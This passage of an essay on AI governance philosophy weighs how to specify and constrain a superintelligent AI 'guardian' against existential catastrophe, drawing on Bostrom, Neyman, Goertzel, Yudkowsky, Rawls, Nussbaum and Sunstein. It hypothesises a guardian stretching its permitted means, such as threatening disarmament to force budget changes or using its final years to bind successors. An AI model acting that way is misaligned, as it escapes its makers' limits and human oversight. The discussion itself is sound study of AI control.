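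Once the probes had arrived, a claim might be harder to ignore than one reader suggests. The reader calls this task unnecessary because everyone would by now ignore the English claim, just as other countries almost completely ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided up the lands outside Europe. But *Beyond Existential Risk* considers it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it even against a much richer attacker, partly because of the enormous distances. If so, the first claims could last for ever, and a guardian that cares about the long-term future has good reason to control them by deciding who may own the stars and when.

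The night watchman would also have to prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as authoritarian rule enforced by AI, and underhanded negotiation. In Neyman's example, it would stop the United States from making Muslim countries sign a deal by threatening to draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad, even though the drawings would break no treaty and injure nobody. His readers also object that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. The night watchman would need a view on which kinds of pressure are fair, and would apply it to the most important negotiations in the world.

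The list grows because Neyman wants the machine to achieve "existential security", which means preventing major catastrophes without forfeiting much of the value of the long-term future. Peacekeeping, surveillance and control over rival AIs mostly serve the first part, while the rules on space and lock-in serve the second. The makers could delete those rules, but then the machine would let somebody peacefully buy the galaxy. Makers who had set out to protect humanity's potential would find that hard to accept.

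Even keeping the peace would affect who gets what. As another reader observes, countries can now resort to war when diplomacy fails, so banning war would change what each country can expect if it refuses a deal. On Earth, the night watchman could start from existing property rights. Nobody owns distant galaxies, so it would need some other starting point there, and any choice would leave some powers worse off. It is also unclear what counts as an invasion. China might send police officers instead of soldiers to arrest people in Taiwan, or a region might try to secede because its government had begun a genocide there. Neyman expects the major powers to settle the foreseeable cases by compromise before they build the machine, perhaps with an exception for Taiwan that he would regret.

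### Safer but worse

A guardian that follows Bostrom's maxipok rule considers only the probability of catastrophe. This can lead it to control people's lives much more than a finer-grained theory of value would allow, even though such a modest-looking rule might seem less likely to turn a guardian into a ruler.

An example is the strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, whose tighter control makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. In the paper, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this will happen during the century. The world government would reduce that risk to zero. If the future is otherwise worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected values are:

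Without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

With the world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

A maxipok guardian would support the world government, because catastrophe is less likely with it, although expected value falls by 4. The paper divides the change into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it:

Change = (P after − P before) × K before + P after × (K after − K before)

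= 0.01 × 100 + 1.00 × (−5) = 1 − 5 = −4

The first part, the existential impact, is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and it is the only part that Maxipok counts. The second, the trajectory impact, is the effect on the future if there is no catastrophe.

With alpha at 0.5, a permanent loss of 40 per cent of the future's value isn't a catastrophe, so a maxipok guardian would accept that loss to reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, even though expected value would fall from 99 to about 59. The guardian could also impose fourteen successive restrictions that each removed 5 per cent of the remaining value. Together they would remove more than half of the future's value, though none would be a catastrophe taken separately.

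Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for altruists, not as an instruction for a machine. He also wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful when many plausible scenarios vary continuously in how good they are. A guardian that followed the rule literally would ignore that advice.

To avoid the mistake, the guardian would have to notice a 5 per cent loss and compare it with a 1 per cent risk. The world government would be worth having if it made the future less than 1 per cent worse. A hedonist might think that contented people lose only half a per cent from tighter control, which would bring the expected value to 99.5 and justify the world government. Someone who cared more about self-government might put the loss at 20 per cent. The guardian therefore needs a theory of value that does more than separate dismal futures from acceptable ones. It could also use that theory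 to compare constitutions, school systems and ways of dividing up space.

If every country freely agreed to the strong world government, Neyman's night watchman would also face a conflict. It would let countries form a world government if none were coerced, but it must prevent lock-in, so it would have to decide which rule took priority.

### Limits on what the guardian may do

The guardian's makers could let it judge futures as finely as they liked and still keep it from ruling, by restricting how it could act on its judgements. They might allow it to destroy weapons and block dangerous training runs but forbid it to interfere with budgets, schools, newspapers or elections. If it then predicted that the voters with the long holidays would cause permanent stagnation, it would not be allowed to stop them. This would remove most of its control over progress and politics.

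It would also let some catastrophes happen, so the guardian would no longer fulfill its broad mandate. Makers who accept this should probably narrow the mandate too, because a machine told to prevent every drastic loss with only a few permitted means has a reason to use those means for purposes they weren't meant for. For example, it could threaten to disarm a country unless the country restored its research budget. A rule about means therefore has to cover threats and offers as well as the use of force.

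Neyman suggests several arrangements of this kind. One system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision fell within the night watchman's role, and a third could carry it out. Separate systems could also handle biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. In a weaker version, the night watchman would have no weapons and would try to prevent wars by persuasion, though a superintelligent diplomat might still have a lot of influence.

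The makers could also limit what the guardian remembers. One of Neyman's readers imagines an AI inspector that searches very widely, but only for self-replicating weapons such as engineered viruses. Its operators would then wipe its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector, and keep only its report on those weapons. Someone else replies that people would have little reason to believe the searches were so limited, and that officials would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

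These limits work best when they are descriptive. "Destroy weapons without injuring anyone" is fairly easy to check, but "Do not interfere with governments formed without coercion" is much harder because people disagree about which kinds of pressure count as coercion.

### An expiry date

A guardian with a fixed term can't make its rule permanent if it obeys the end date. A machine can also apply a date without judging anything, which is a great advantage. Goertzel chose 200 years, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary number. He compares the guardian to a human nanny, who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

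Yet his nanny would hand power to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. Somebody, or the nanny itself, would have to choose that AI and its goals, and that choice could matter more than anything the nanny did during its term. If nobody had solved the hard problems by then, Goertzel suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody might find a fatal flaw in the plan shortly after the start, when it was too late to undo it.

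A fixed term also doesn't limit how long the effects of a guardian's decisions last. Over 200 years, a guardian could change what ten generations learned and believed, and approve claims to other solar systems that nobody could later reverse. A broad mandate would give it a motive to use its last years making sure its successors couldn't ruin the future. The expiry date would need to take priority over the mandate, even if the guardian forecast a disaster for the day after it left.

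The rule for renewing a guardian's term may matter as much as the term's length. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends reauthorization clauses for major international laws, so that each law lapses unless people approve it again. Neyman's night watchman instead continues until the world's major powers agree by consensus to change its duties or retire it, so any one of them could keep it in place. If renewing a guardian required the same consensus, any one of them could end its rule by refusing. Lapsing by default protects people better from a bad guardian, but it would also let one reckless government remove a good one, perhaps when weapons were more dangerous than they had been when the guardian began.

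### Leaving the judgement to people

To keep the guardian from imposing its own values, its makers could tell it to use other people's. Goertzel's nanny already avoids anything a strong majority of people would oppose, which would rule out many horrors. But the nanny predicts what people would think instead of holding a vote, and its prediction may depend on how it imagines describing the action to them. The rule also protects minorities poorly. If a plan would destroy the way of life of 2 per cent of the world's people and everyone else was indifferent, no strong majority would oppose it.

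Neyman proposes something like a court, in which humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistance would settle unclear cases. He leaves open who would appoint the judges. A court would give people a real voice, and it could limit itself to questions about what the mandate means. But if nine judges could tell an unbeatable machine which futures were unacceptable, they would have the power of a world government, and a broad mandate would give them many cases to decide.

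His other suggestion is to have the night watchman resolve ambiguities itself. It might simulate a panel of people to find out what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain among the world's powers, weighted by how much power each has. Either method could be fast enough to deal with an attack. But a panel of bioethicists would probably disagree with a panel of software engineers about human enhancement, and the bargain would give Luxembourg almost no say.

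The most ambitious plan of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his "volition". The AI would work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes cohered.

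A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so coherence here isn't a majority vote. Preventing something would also take less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future, which would suit a guardian. But Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building these rules into the AI's first version, because they could make the programmers' early mistakes harder to correct.

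An AI guardian that follows such a procedure still depends on a theory of value, which its makers supply. The guardian's own part can reasonably be described as reporting what other people value, since predicting a judgement is different from making one. An official who counts votes likewise doesn't need any political opinions, but can only start counting once somebody has decided who may vote and how many votes it takes to win. The guardian's makers have to make similar decisions, which amount to a theory about whose judgements determine which futures are bad, and under what conditions.

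Yudkowsky acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and he expects the programmers' choices to make huge differences. He would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. An alternative is to follow each person's volition separately, but he thinks that would make the rules for how individuals affect one another permanent from the start. He admits that under his collective method, 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still declines to add a bill of rights, because he expects that he would get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten.

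Instead, he considers appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he then imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have begun to doubt abolition. A Last Judge from 1800 might have prevented the world that most people now prefer, and a judge today could make the same kind of mistake.

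The procedures can also give different answers about the same event. Suppose 55 per cent of people want the permanent ban on altering human nature and 45 per cent oppose it. If a strong majority means two-thirds, Goertzel's rule would let the nanny either enforce the ban or prevent it, so its other goals would decide. The outcome of Neyman's bargain would depend on which governments were on each side and how powerful they were. Yudkowsky's method would depend on what people would think after learning much more. If they would still disagree, the AI would leave the question open, so there would be no permanent ban, which is the outcome the 45 per cent wanted.

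## Protecting only the goods that most moral views share

The procedures for consulting people are all meant to settle questions that divide them. The guardian's makers could instead leave those questions open and tell it to protect a short list of minimal goods, such as survival, enough to eat and freedom from torture, which are worth protecting on nearly every moral view. A Muslim, a hedonist and an environmentalist could all endorse the list for their own reasons, so the guardian wouldn't need to know who was right about the best future.

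Bostrom's 2013 paper provides much of the case for this. Besides Adams's view of humanity's future as a shared project, it describes several other outlooks that oppose existential catastrophe. People who value the satisfaction of preferences above all would object because a catastrophe would frustrate many strong ones. People who want informed public deliberation to decide policy could expect most of the world to favour prevention, even if nobody spoke for future generations. Others believe each generation holds humanity's inheritance in trust and must pass it on. Religious believers might think God would be displeased if people destroyed his masterpiece. And someone with no moral theory could reason that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everybody is presumably wrong too.

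People with different moral views can also agree that a future with survivors is bad, as in Bostrom's example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem. A utilitarian objects to the misery, a liberal objects that people who spend all day looking for food can't choose how to live, and a conservationist objects to the dead forests. All three would tell the guardian to prevent that future.

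Most of the arguments in Bostrom's survey are about extinction, though. Someone who wants to pass on humanity's inheritance has a clear reason to stop a plague that would kill everyone, but much less reason to care whether people ever reach technological maturity. Bostrom also accepts that the moral views he surveys differ over how bad a catastrophe would be and how much priority to give to preventing it. So his survey supports protecting a short list of shared goods better than it supports the broad mandate to prevent the loss of humanity's potential.

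### Agreement without a shared theory

The best-known account of this kind of agreement is *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), by the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls starts from the fact that people in free countries hold conflicting views about the purpose of life, and will go on doing so. A government could get everyone to share a single view only by oppressing them. He therefore looks for principles of justice that people with opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines can each support on their own moral grounds. He calls such agreement an overlapping consensus. In his main example, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a general philosophy of freedom, and a third person, who has no such philosophy, thinks the political principles are good enough by themselves.

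Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was only because neither could win, and they would have stopped once one side became strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each side would keep to the principles even if it became dominant. The makers of a guardian could test their list in the same way, by asking whether each party would have written it without having to bargain. A list that failed might still last, because the guardian would keep enforcing it, but people could then be stuck with a truce that none of them wanted any more.

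Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies, whose citizens have grown up with the same democratic ideas. The world shares much less of a political culture. Rawls also agreed with Kant that a world state would either be an oppressive autocracy or suffer constant civil wars, so he might not have welcomed this use of his theory.

He also needed a way to compare how well off people are without settling what makes a life good. He used primary goods, which are things people need whatever else they want. They include basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. A monk and a racing driver want very different lives, but both need food and the freedom to choose. A guardian could protect goods like these without judging either way of life.

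The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives a more detailed list. A capability is something a person is actually able to do or be. Her ten central capabilities are:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, or forming and examining one's own plan of life
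- living with others as an equal
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

A society that leaves anyone below a minimum level of any of these is not fully just, however rich it is. Nussbaum requires only the ability, not the activity, because more people can accept that. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics and would deeply resent compulsory voting, but they endorse the right to vote.

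A guardian's list would have to be shorter than Nussbaum's, because hers includes choice in reproduction and protection from discrimination based on sexual orientation, which many moral and religious views reject. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She would recommend it to every country, but would allow military or economic sanctions only in very grave cases involving traditionally recognized crimes against humanity. Genocide would qualify, but refusing to educate girls presumably wouldn't. A defender of a minimal guardian could reasonably have it intervene in about the same cases.

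People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on any principle behind it. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and another because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. In another of Sunstein's examples, the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission tried to set punishments for federal crimes. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no detailed evidence about what deters criminals, so they gave up on theory and based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

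By Sunstein's account, Rawls mainly hopes that people who disagree about particular cases can agree on abstract principles, while Sunstein is more interested in agreement on cases among people who disagree about principles. His 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* describes how participants in legal disputes who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. People also reach abstract agreements, but these leave whoever applies them to decide much of what they mean. American legislators, for example, have told agencies to make regulation "reasonable" or to provide "a margin of safety", and the agencies have had to decide what those words meant.

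"Prevent the loss of humanity's potential" is an agreement of this kind. Millions of people could sign it while disagreeing about whether a small, contented Earth would be a catastrophe, and the guardian would have to decide for them. "Prevent mass starvation" leaves the guardian much less to decide, and it also covers threats nobody has imagined, such as a new crop disease.

### Human rights as a ready-made list

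In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that AI designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can all consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not persuade everyone else with evidence and reasoning, and imposing it through a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

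One of Gabriel's suggestions is human rights. Most people accept that individuals deserve some protection from violence, whatever society they live in, and scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But he sees a trade-off. Negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have much less support. The lack of guidance about goals is a serious drawback for an AI assistant, which has to decide what to do, but much less of one for a guardian, whose job is only to stop certain things.

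Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on principles for AI "may be premature". Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found that many converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that there was substantial disagreement about what these principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Nussbaum has a similar worry about rights, since people who use the same word can disagree about who has rights and what they have rights to.

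The published proposal closest to a minimal guardian is *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), which prefers human rights to the full range of human values because countries could agree on those rights. Countries justify their protections on different religious, ethical or political grounds, but the protections largely overlap. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) also treats human rights as a baseline to which communities can add, but acknowledges that cultural relativists dispute whether they are universal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that people might fail to agree, but expects agreement on norms to be far easier than agreement on a measure that ranks all consequences. A guardian with a broad mandate would need something much closer to that measure.

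Some later work relies less on existing agreement. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that neither crowdsourcing nor training on human feedback or a written constitution can make an AI's morally controversial answers legitimate when reasonable people disagree. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with whatever principles fair processes produce. A guardian that followed this proposal would again need votes and panels, whose results depend on who takes part. A short list of shared goods is attractive partly because it might make those votes and panels unnecessary.

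### Acting only where everyone agrees

Suppose the guardian's makers consult four people with different moral views, and the guardian may act only where all four agree. They consider four permanent futures:

- **Expansion:** A rich civilization alters its own biology and settles other stars.
- **Small Earth:** A billion contented people stay on Earth and invent nothing important.
- **Remnant:** A few million people live miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, and most of their children die young.
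- **Tyranny:** A regime rules ten billion people by terror and routine torture, but keeps its schools and laboratories open.

They rank the futures from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

| Person | Expansion | Small Earth | Remnant | Tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Egalitarian | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Defender of unaltered human life | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Believer in humanity as a shared project | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

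The utilitarian ranks the Tyranny last because ten billion bad lives are worse than a few million. The egalitarian prefers the Small Earth to the Expansion, fearing that altered people would dominate everyone else. The defender of unaltered life ranks the Remnant last because so few of its children grow up. The believer in a shared project also ranks it last, because its science and culture are gone.

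All four people rank the Expansion and the Small Earth above both the Remnant and the Tyranny. They split two against two on whether the Expansion is better than the Small Earth, and on whether the Remnant is better than the Tyranny. The guardian would therefore stop a coup that was about to turn either of the good futures into the Tyranny, and it would let people decide whether to settle the stars. But if it could prevent a coup or a collapse and not both, it would have no basis for choosing.

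This is a partial ranking, and consulting more people can only reduce the number of settled pairs. An environmentalist who wanted other planets left untouched might prefer the Remnant to the Expansion, which would leave the guardian with no instruction about that pair. If twenty people ranked two futures at random, they would all agree once in 524,288 times on average. Nearly all real people want to eat and to avoid pain, so their rankings aren't random. These shared wants are a good reason to expect wide agreement about the Remnant and the Tyranny, but not about the Expansion.

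The makers might relax the rule and let the guardian act when three out of four people agree. But majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose four people rank futures A, B, C and D in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of them prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. Whichever future the world was heading for, the guardian would have permission to replace it with another. Gabriel mentions difficulties of this sort, which voting theorists have studied since Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Requiring unanimity avoids the cycle but gives each person a veto.

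### When the listed goods conflict

The guardian may be able to protect one listed good only by sacrificing another. Suppose people can make deadly viruses at home, and the only sure way to stop them is to confine everyone indoors forever. Survival and freedom of movement might both be on the list. Nussbaum does not say how much of one capability should be given up for a gain in another. She accepts that practical priorities may be necessary for a time, but considers it a failure of justice to neglect one capability to promote the others.

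A defender can reply that many of these conflicts come from limited means. A human government facing a plague may have to choose between a lockdown and many deaths, while a superintelligent guardian might filter the air or produce a vaccine in a day. Rawls similarly advises people to design their institutions to make intractable conflicts unlikely, because he thinks only a few questions of justice have generally acceptable answers. For any conflicts that remained, the AI's makers could add a priority rule, such as "humanity's survival comes first".

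That rule is short and would be popular, but a guardian that followed it strictly would confine everyone for ever even to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A more sensible rule would specify how much freedom to give up for a given gain in safety. Hardly anyone would object to a week indoors to prevent certain extinction, but people would disagree about a year indoors to remove a 1 per cent risk. So the list needs some weighing of goods, and it needs more weighing if dangerous technology is easy to make and hard to counter by gentler means.

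### How much loss is drastic

People can agree that something is bad and still disagree about whether it is bad enough for the guardian to step in. Suppose four people value extinction at 0 and a future without a mild but permanent dictatorship at 100, but value life under the dictatorship at 5, 20, 40 and 60. Alpha is the share of the future's value that must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. If alpha is 0.5, three of them would count the takeover as one. If alpha is 0.9, only one person would, so the four disagree at either threshold.

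The makers could avoid this by setting a minimum level of each listed good and counting the people below it. They might agree, for example, that it is a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the world's people will permanently lack food or live under threat of torture. The guardian could apply this rule mostly by measuring and forecasting. People who disagree about the value of whole futures could accept the figure, just as people in one of Sunstein's examples accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without having much of a theory of punishment.

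A threshold of a tenth of humanity is arbitrary. At a half, the guardian would allow a regime to starve 40 per cent of humanity for ever, while at one in a million, it would become a world police force. But many figures in between would be tolerable, and the makers could choose one openly and in advance. This is probably the problem that the short list handles best. The list's drawback is that the guardian would ignore any loss, however large, that left people above the minimum.

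### Whose agreement counts

Gabriel asks whether AI should consider the interests of animals and of people not yet born. Neither can take part in an agreement. This may not matter much for future people, because survival, food and safety are among the things they are most likely to want, whatever they believe. Gabriel also discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. If they also didn't know which century they would live in, they would have a strong reason to protect people in every century.

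Most people eat meat, so a consensus of living humans would give farm animals very little protection. Nussbaum's list mentions other species, but only as something that humans should be able to live with and care about. A defender of this approach could answer that an AI that protects only shared goods wouldn't stop anyone from helping animals, and that people could add animals to the list if enough of them came to support it. This is a reasonable answer for a vegetarian who hopes to persuade others, but farm animals would have little protection until opinion changed.

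The hardest case is digital minds. In Rawls's theory, a person is someone with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person with valid claims. They don't think current systems qualify, and they expect that an AI would qualify only if it were deliberately designed to. They tentatively favour accepting such AIs as persons while working out new terms for a society that includes them, because giving them exactly the same rights and duties as humans would ignore how much the two differ.

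An AI like this would have no use for food and could feel no pain, but it might object strongly to someone rewriting its goals. It is also unclear what survival means for something that can run as a thousand copies. If the AI's agreement counts, the list of minimal goods may have to change. Excluding it would mean taking a side on a disputed moral question before listing any goods. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) suggests that public deliberation about AI consciousness might discover or construct forms of overlapping consensus. That may well help, but people would first have to decide whether AIs could take part. Starting with the humans alive today is practical, but the AI's makers would also have to defend it as a moral choice.

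### People who would not mind extinction

Bostrom cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Some people who care above all about suffering might go further and welcome an early end. If the guardian needed everyone's agreement to protect a good, these people could keep survival, the most obvious one, off the list.

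Lenman's view is easy to accommodate. The rule could let the guardian act when some people favour acting and nobody opposes it, and someone who is indifferent has no reason to object. A person who would welcome extinction is harder to include, but even they have reasons to oppose most of the ways it could happen. A plague that killed everyone would cause terrible suffering and kill people who wanted to live. So nearly everyone could agree that the guardian should prevent mass killing, even if they disagree about extinction itself. This agreement would not cover a population that peacefully stopped having children.

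A few people might still want to release the plague. Rawls admits that people seeking a consensus must sometimes contradict somebody. If a man insists that the salvation of a whole people justifies civil war, others may have to deny it, though they should assert no more of their own beliefs than necessary. The guardian's makers could likewise overrule anyone who wanted to release the plague, but they would then be relying on agreement among the people whose agreement they were willing to count. Rawls's consensus is similarly selective. It includes the doctrines likely to thrive in a more or less just democracy, and the agreed principles themselves determine what counts as just.

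Even a complete consensus could be wrong. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices. Nussbaum observed in 2003 that about half of American states still did not treat nonconsensual sex within marriage as genuine rape. She argues that the demands of Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists were justified long before most people accepted them. A minimal list written in 1800 would probably have left out a lot. But an omission does less harm than an error in a complete theory of value, because the guardian would enforce no view on what the list left out, and reformers could keep arguing for it.

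### Where there is no agreement

Under the unamendable constitution discussed earlier, which makes one religion compulsory, machines will block every other form of worship, but everyone will have food, medical care and safety from violence. Nussbaum's list includes freedom of religion, but many followers of the compulsory religion would leave it off theirs, so the guardian has no consensus to act on.

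Standing aside would not be neutral, because the AI would be letting the religion become permanent. Blocking every disputed permanent change would also favor some views over others, because one objector could then stop the settlement of another planet. A vote would not be neutral either, because it would bring back the disputes about voting rules.

The natural choice for a minimal guardian is not to intervene. If it lets two people make a foolish marriage or a legislature pass a bad law, it has not made those decisions itself. Rawls, too, thinks that political wisdom consists in identifying the few questions that people can satisfactorily resolve, especially the urgent ones. A guardian that tried to settle the other questions would become the kind of ruler its makers wanted to avoid.

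Protecting only widely shared goods is a good answer for decisions that people can reverse. Sunstein values modest legal rulings partly because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world." They may win the next case. The people who lose to the compulsory religion can never reverse their loss, because the machines will prevent another decision.

A guardian that also keeps the peace makes people who live under a hated law worse off. In the past, they could sometimes overthrow the law by force. If the guardian disarmed anyone who started a war, it would disarm the rebels and leave the law in place. Even without taking a side on religion, it would protect whichever side made its law permanent first. The guardian's makers could tell it to tolerate rebellions against unjust laws, but they would need a consensus about which laws were unjust.

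### A thin theory of value

A minimal guardian still needs a theory of value, but the theory doesn't have to be comprehensive. The guardian's list implies that the Small Earth is better than the Remnant because its people have enough to eat and their children survive, and this is a claim about what makes one future better than another. The list could be as limited as Nussbaum's theory of justice, which, she says in her later book *Creating Capabilities*, offers no comprehensive account of value and no overall assessment of the quality of life in a society.

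The result is a thin theory of value, made up of a partial ranking, some minimum levels and probably a rule about priorities. It has two large advantages over a thicker theory. First, the makers can do most of the judging in advance, which leaves the guardian mainly to measure and forecast things like deaths, hunger and imprisonment. Second, most people living under the guardian would already accept the ranking, so they would have much less reason to complain that it was imposing someone else's values. Dissenters would still have that complaint, and so might anyone whose views the makers had not counted.

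The guardian would keep only part of the broad mandate. It would prevent any extinction that involved mass killing, but not a voluntary one. It would prevent permanent stagnation if people were starving or in danger, but would allow a comfortable plateau. It would also prevent some flawed realizations, such as a technologically advanced tyranny that tortured people. But it would not stop people from gradually and willingly letting machines without consciousness replace them, and it would not intervene in a very happy civilization that lacked some other crucial good.

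How much value this leaves unprotected depends on one's theory of value. If a guardian let people settle for the small Earth, a total utilitarian would think it had allowed almost everything of value to be lost. Someone who cared only about people alive today, and did not expect progress to lengthen their lives much, might think it had protected nearly everything that mattered.

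## Keeping options open instead of ranking futures

A guardian that protects only shared goods has no reason to stop the constitution that makes one religion compulsory forever. But people who disagree about religion might agree that nobody should settle the question permanently, since anyone could be wrong. So the guardian's makers could tell it to protect people's ability to find out what is valuable and act on it later. It would then block the constitution, whichever religion it imposed, because nobody could ever amend it.

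This guardian would treat opposing sides alike. It would stop governments from permanently banning the alteration of human nature, and it would also stop anyone from irreversibly altering everyone. This would delay both sides, but either could still win later. The guardian doesn't seem to need to rank futures to do any of this.

### Bostrom's case for waiting

Bostrom argues for keeping options open in his 2013 paper because he thinks our understanding of value may be confused, and we may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes. Suppose a genie could perfectly carry out any wish humanity made for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was dismally flawed.

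If people are this uncertain about their ultimate aims, Bostrom argues, there is great option value in preserving their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. He would like humanity to reach a position with:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement
- a far greater ability to solve global coordination problems
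- far more advanced technology and more physical resources
- values that have escaped corruption along the way, and have improved if possible

Better judgement would help people predict where each option leads. Coordination, technology and resources would give them more options, and uncorrupted values would make them more likely to want the good ones.

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair to explain why he doesn't recommend standing still. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but in midair it is burning fuel and will soon run out. Hovering would use less fuel, but the rocket would still crash eventually. The better policy is to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom admits that nobody knows the equivalent policy for humanity, and that some technologies could doom a civilization that acquired them before it had enough insight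 and coordination.

A guardian that followed the analogy would have to do more than prevent irreversible choices. It would also have to help people become wiser, better coordinated and more powerful, in a safe order. In the analogy, the voters who keep cutting the research budget to have longer holidays are hovering, so this guardian would have a reason to overrule them. A more modest guardian could protect the voters' ability to change their minds without forcing them to do so, but it would follow only part of Bostrom's advice.

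### The long reflection

Ord's account of potential also seems to suit a guardian that keeps options open, but that guardian would still need a theory of value. In a 2020 podcast interview, Ord describes humanity's potential as the set of all the futures it could bring about. Extinction would leave only one future, the one without people, and an irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia would leave only a small set of bad ones. Ord then says that our potential is the *value* of the best futures we could realistically reach. A guardian could try to keep the set large without a theory of value, but it couldn't tell whether the best futures were still in it.

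*What is existential security*, a summary of part of Ord's book, quotes his three-phase plan for humanity. People would first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. They would then begin the long reflection to work out what kind of future is best. They would start trying to achieve that future only after the reflection.

Ord hopes the long reflection would find the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or else the answer that people would converge on under ideal conditions. If reason could not settle some disputes, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies among them. He guesses it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before making major irreversible changes. Most of life would carry on meanwhile, as it did during the Renaissance. People could take bold steps before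 the reflection was finished, as long as they were confident enough about the broad shape of their goal.

Other proposals would take much longer. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes estimates ranging from centuries (Ord) to "perhaps" a million years (MacAskill).

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses "viatopia" for a halfway point from which society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. He argues that people can often recognise a good halfway point without knowing their destination. For example, walkers lost in the wilderness should head for higher ground, and a teenager with no idea what to do in life still benefits from a good education.

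Rawls listed primary goods that people need whatever else they want, and MacAskill provisionally suggests equivalents for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. He would add conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many different futures possible and organizing debate so that better arguments win over time.

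Such goods would serve a great many purposes, though perhaps not all. An Amish parent might say that a long education makes an Amish life harder to choose. Someone who wants humanity to stay small and contented on Earth could similarly see abundant technology as a setback.

### What waiting is worth

The idea of option value comes from economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more should count the loss of options against an irreversible decision. A government that leaves a canyon alone this year can still flood it next year, but it can't easily restore a flooded canyon. So it may be right to postpone a dam even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

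The same reasoning applies when people are uncertain about morality. Suppose two moral views are equally likely to be true, and humanity has to make an irreversible choice between the futures they recommend. The choice is worth 100 if it fits the true view and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting reduces the value of the eventual outcome by 10 per cent, but reflection during that time has a probability *q* of revealing which view is true. If it doesn't, people will have to guess, just as they would have without waiting.

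Choosing now: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

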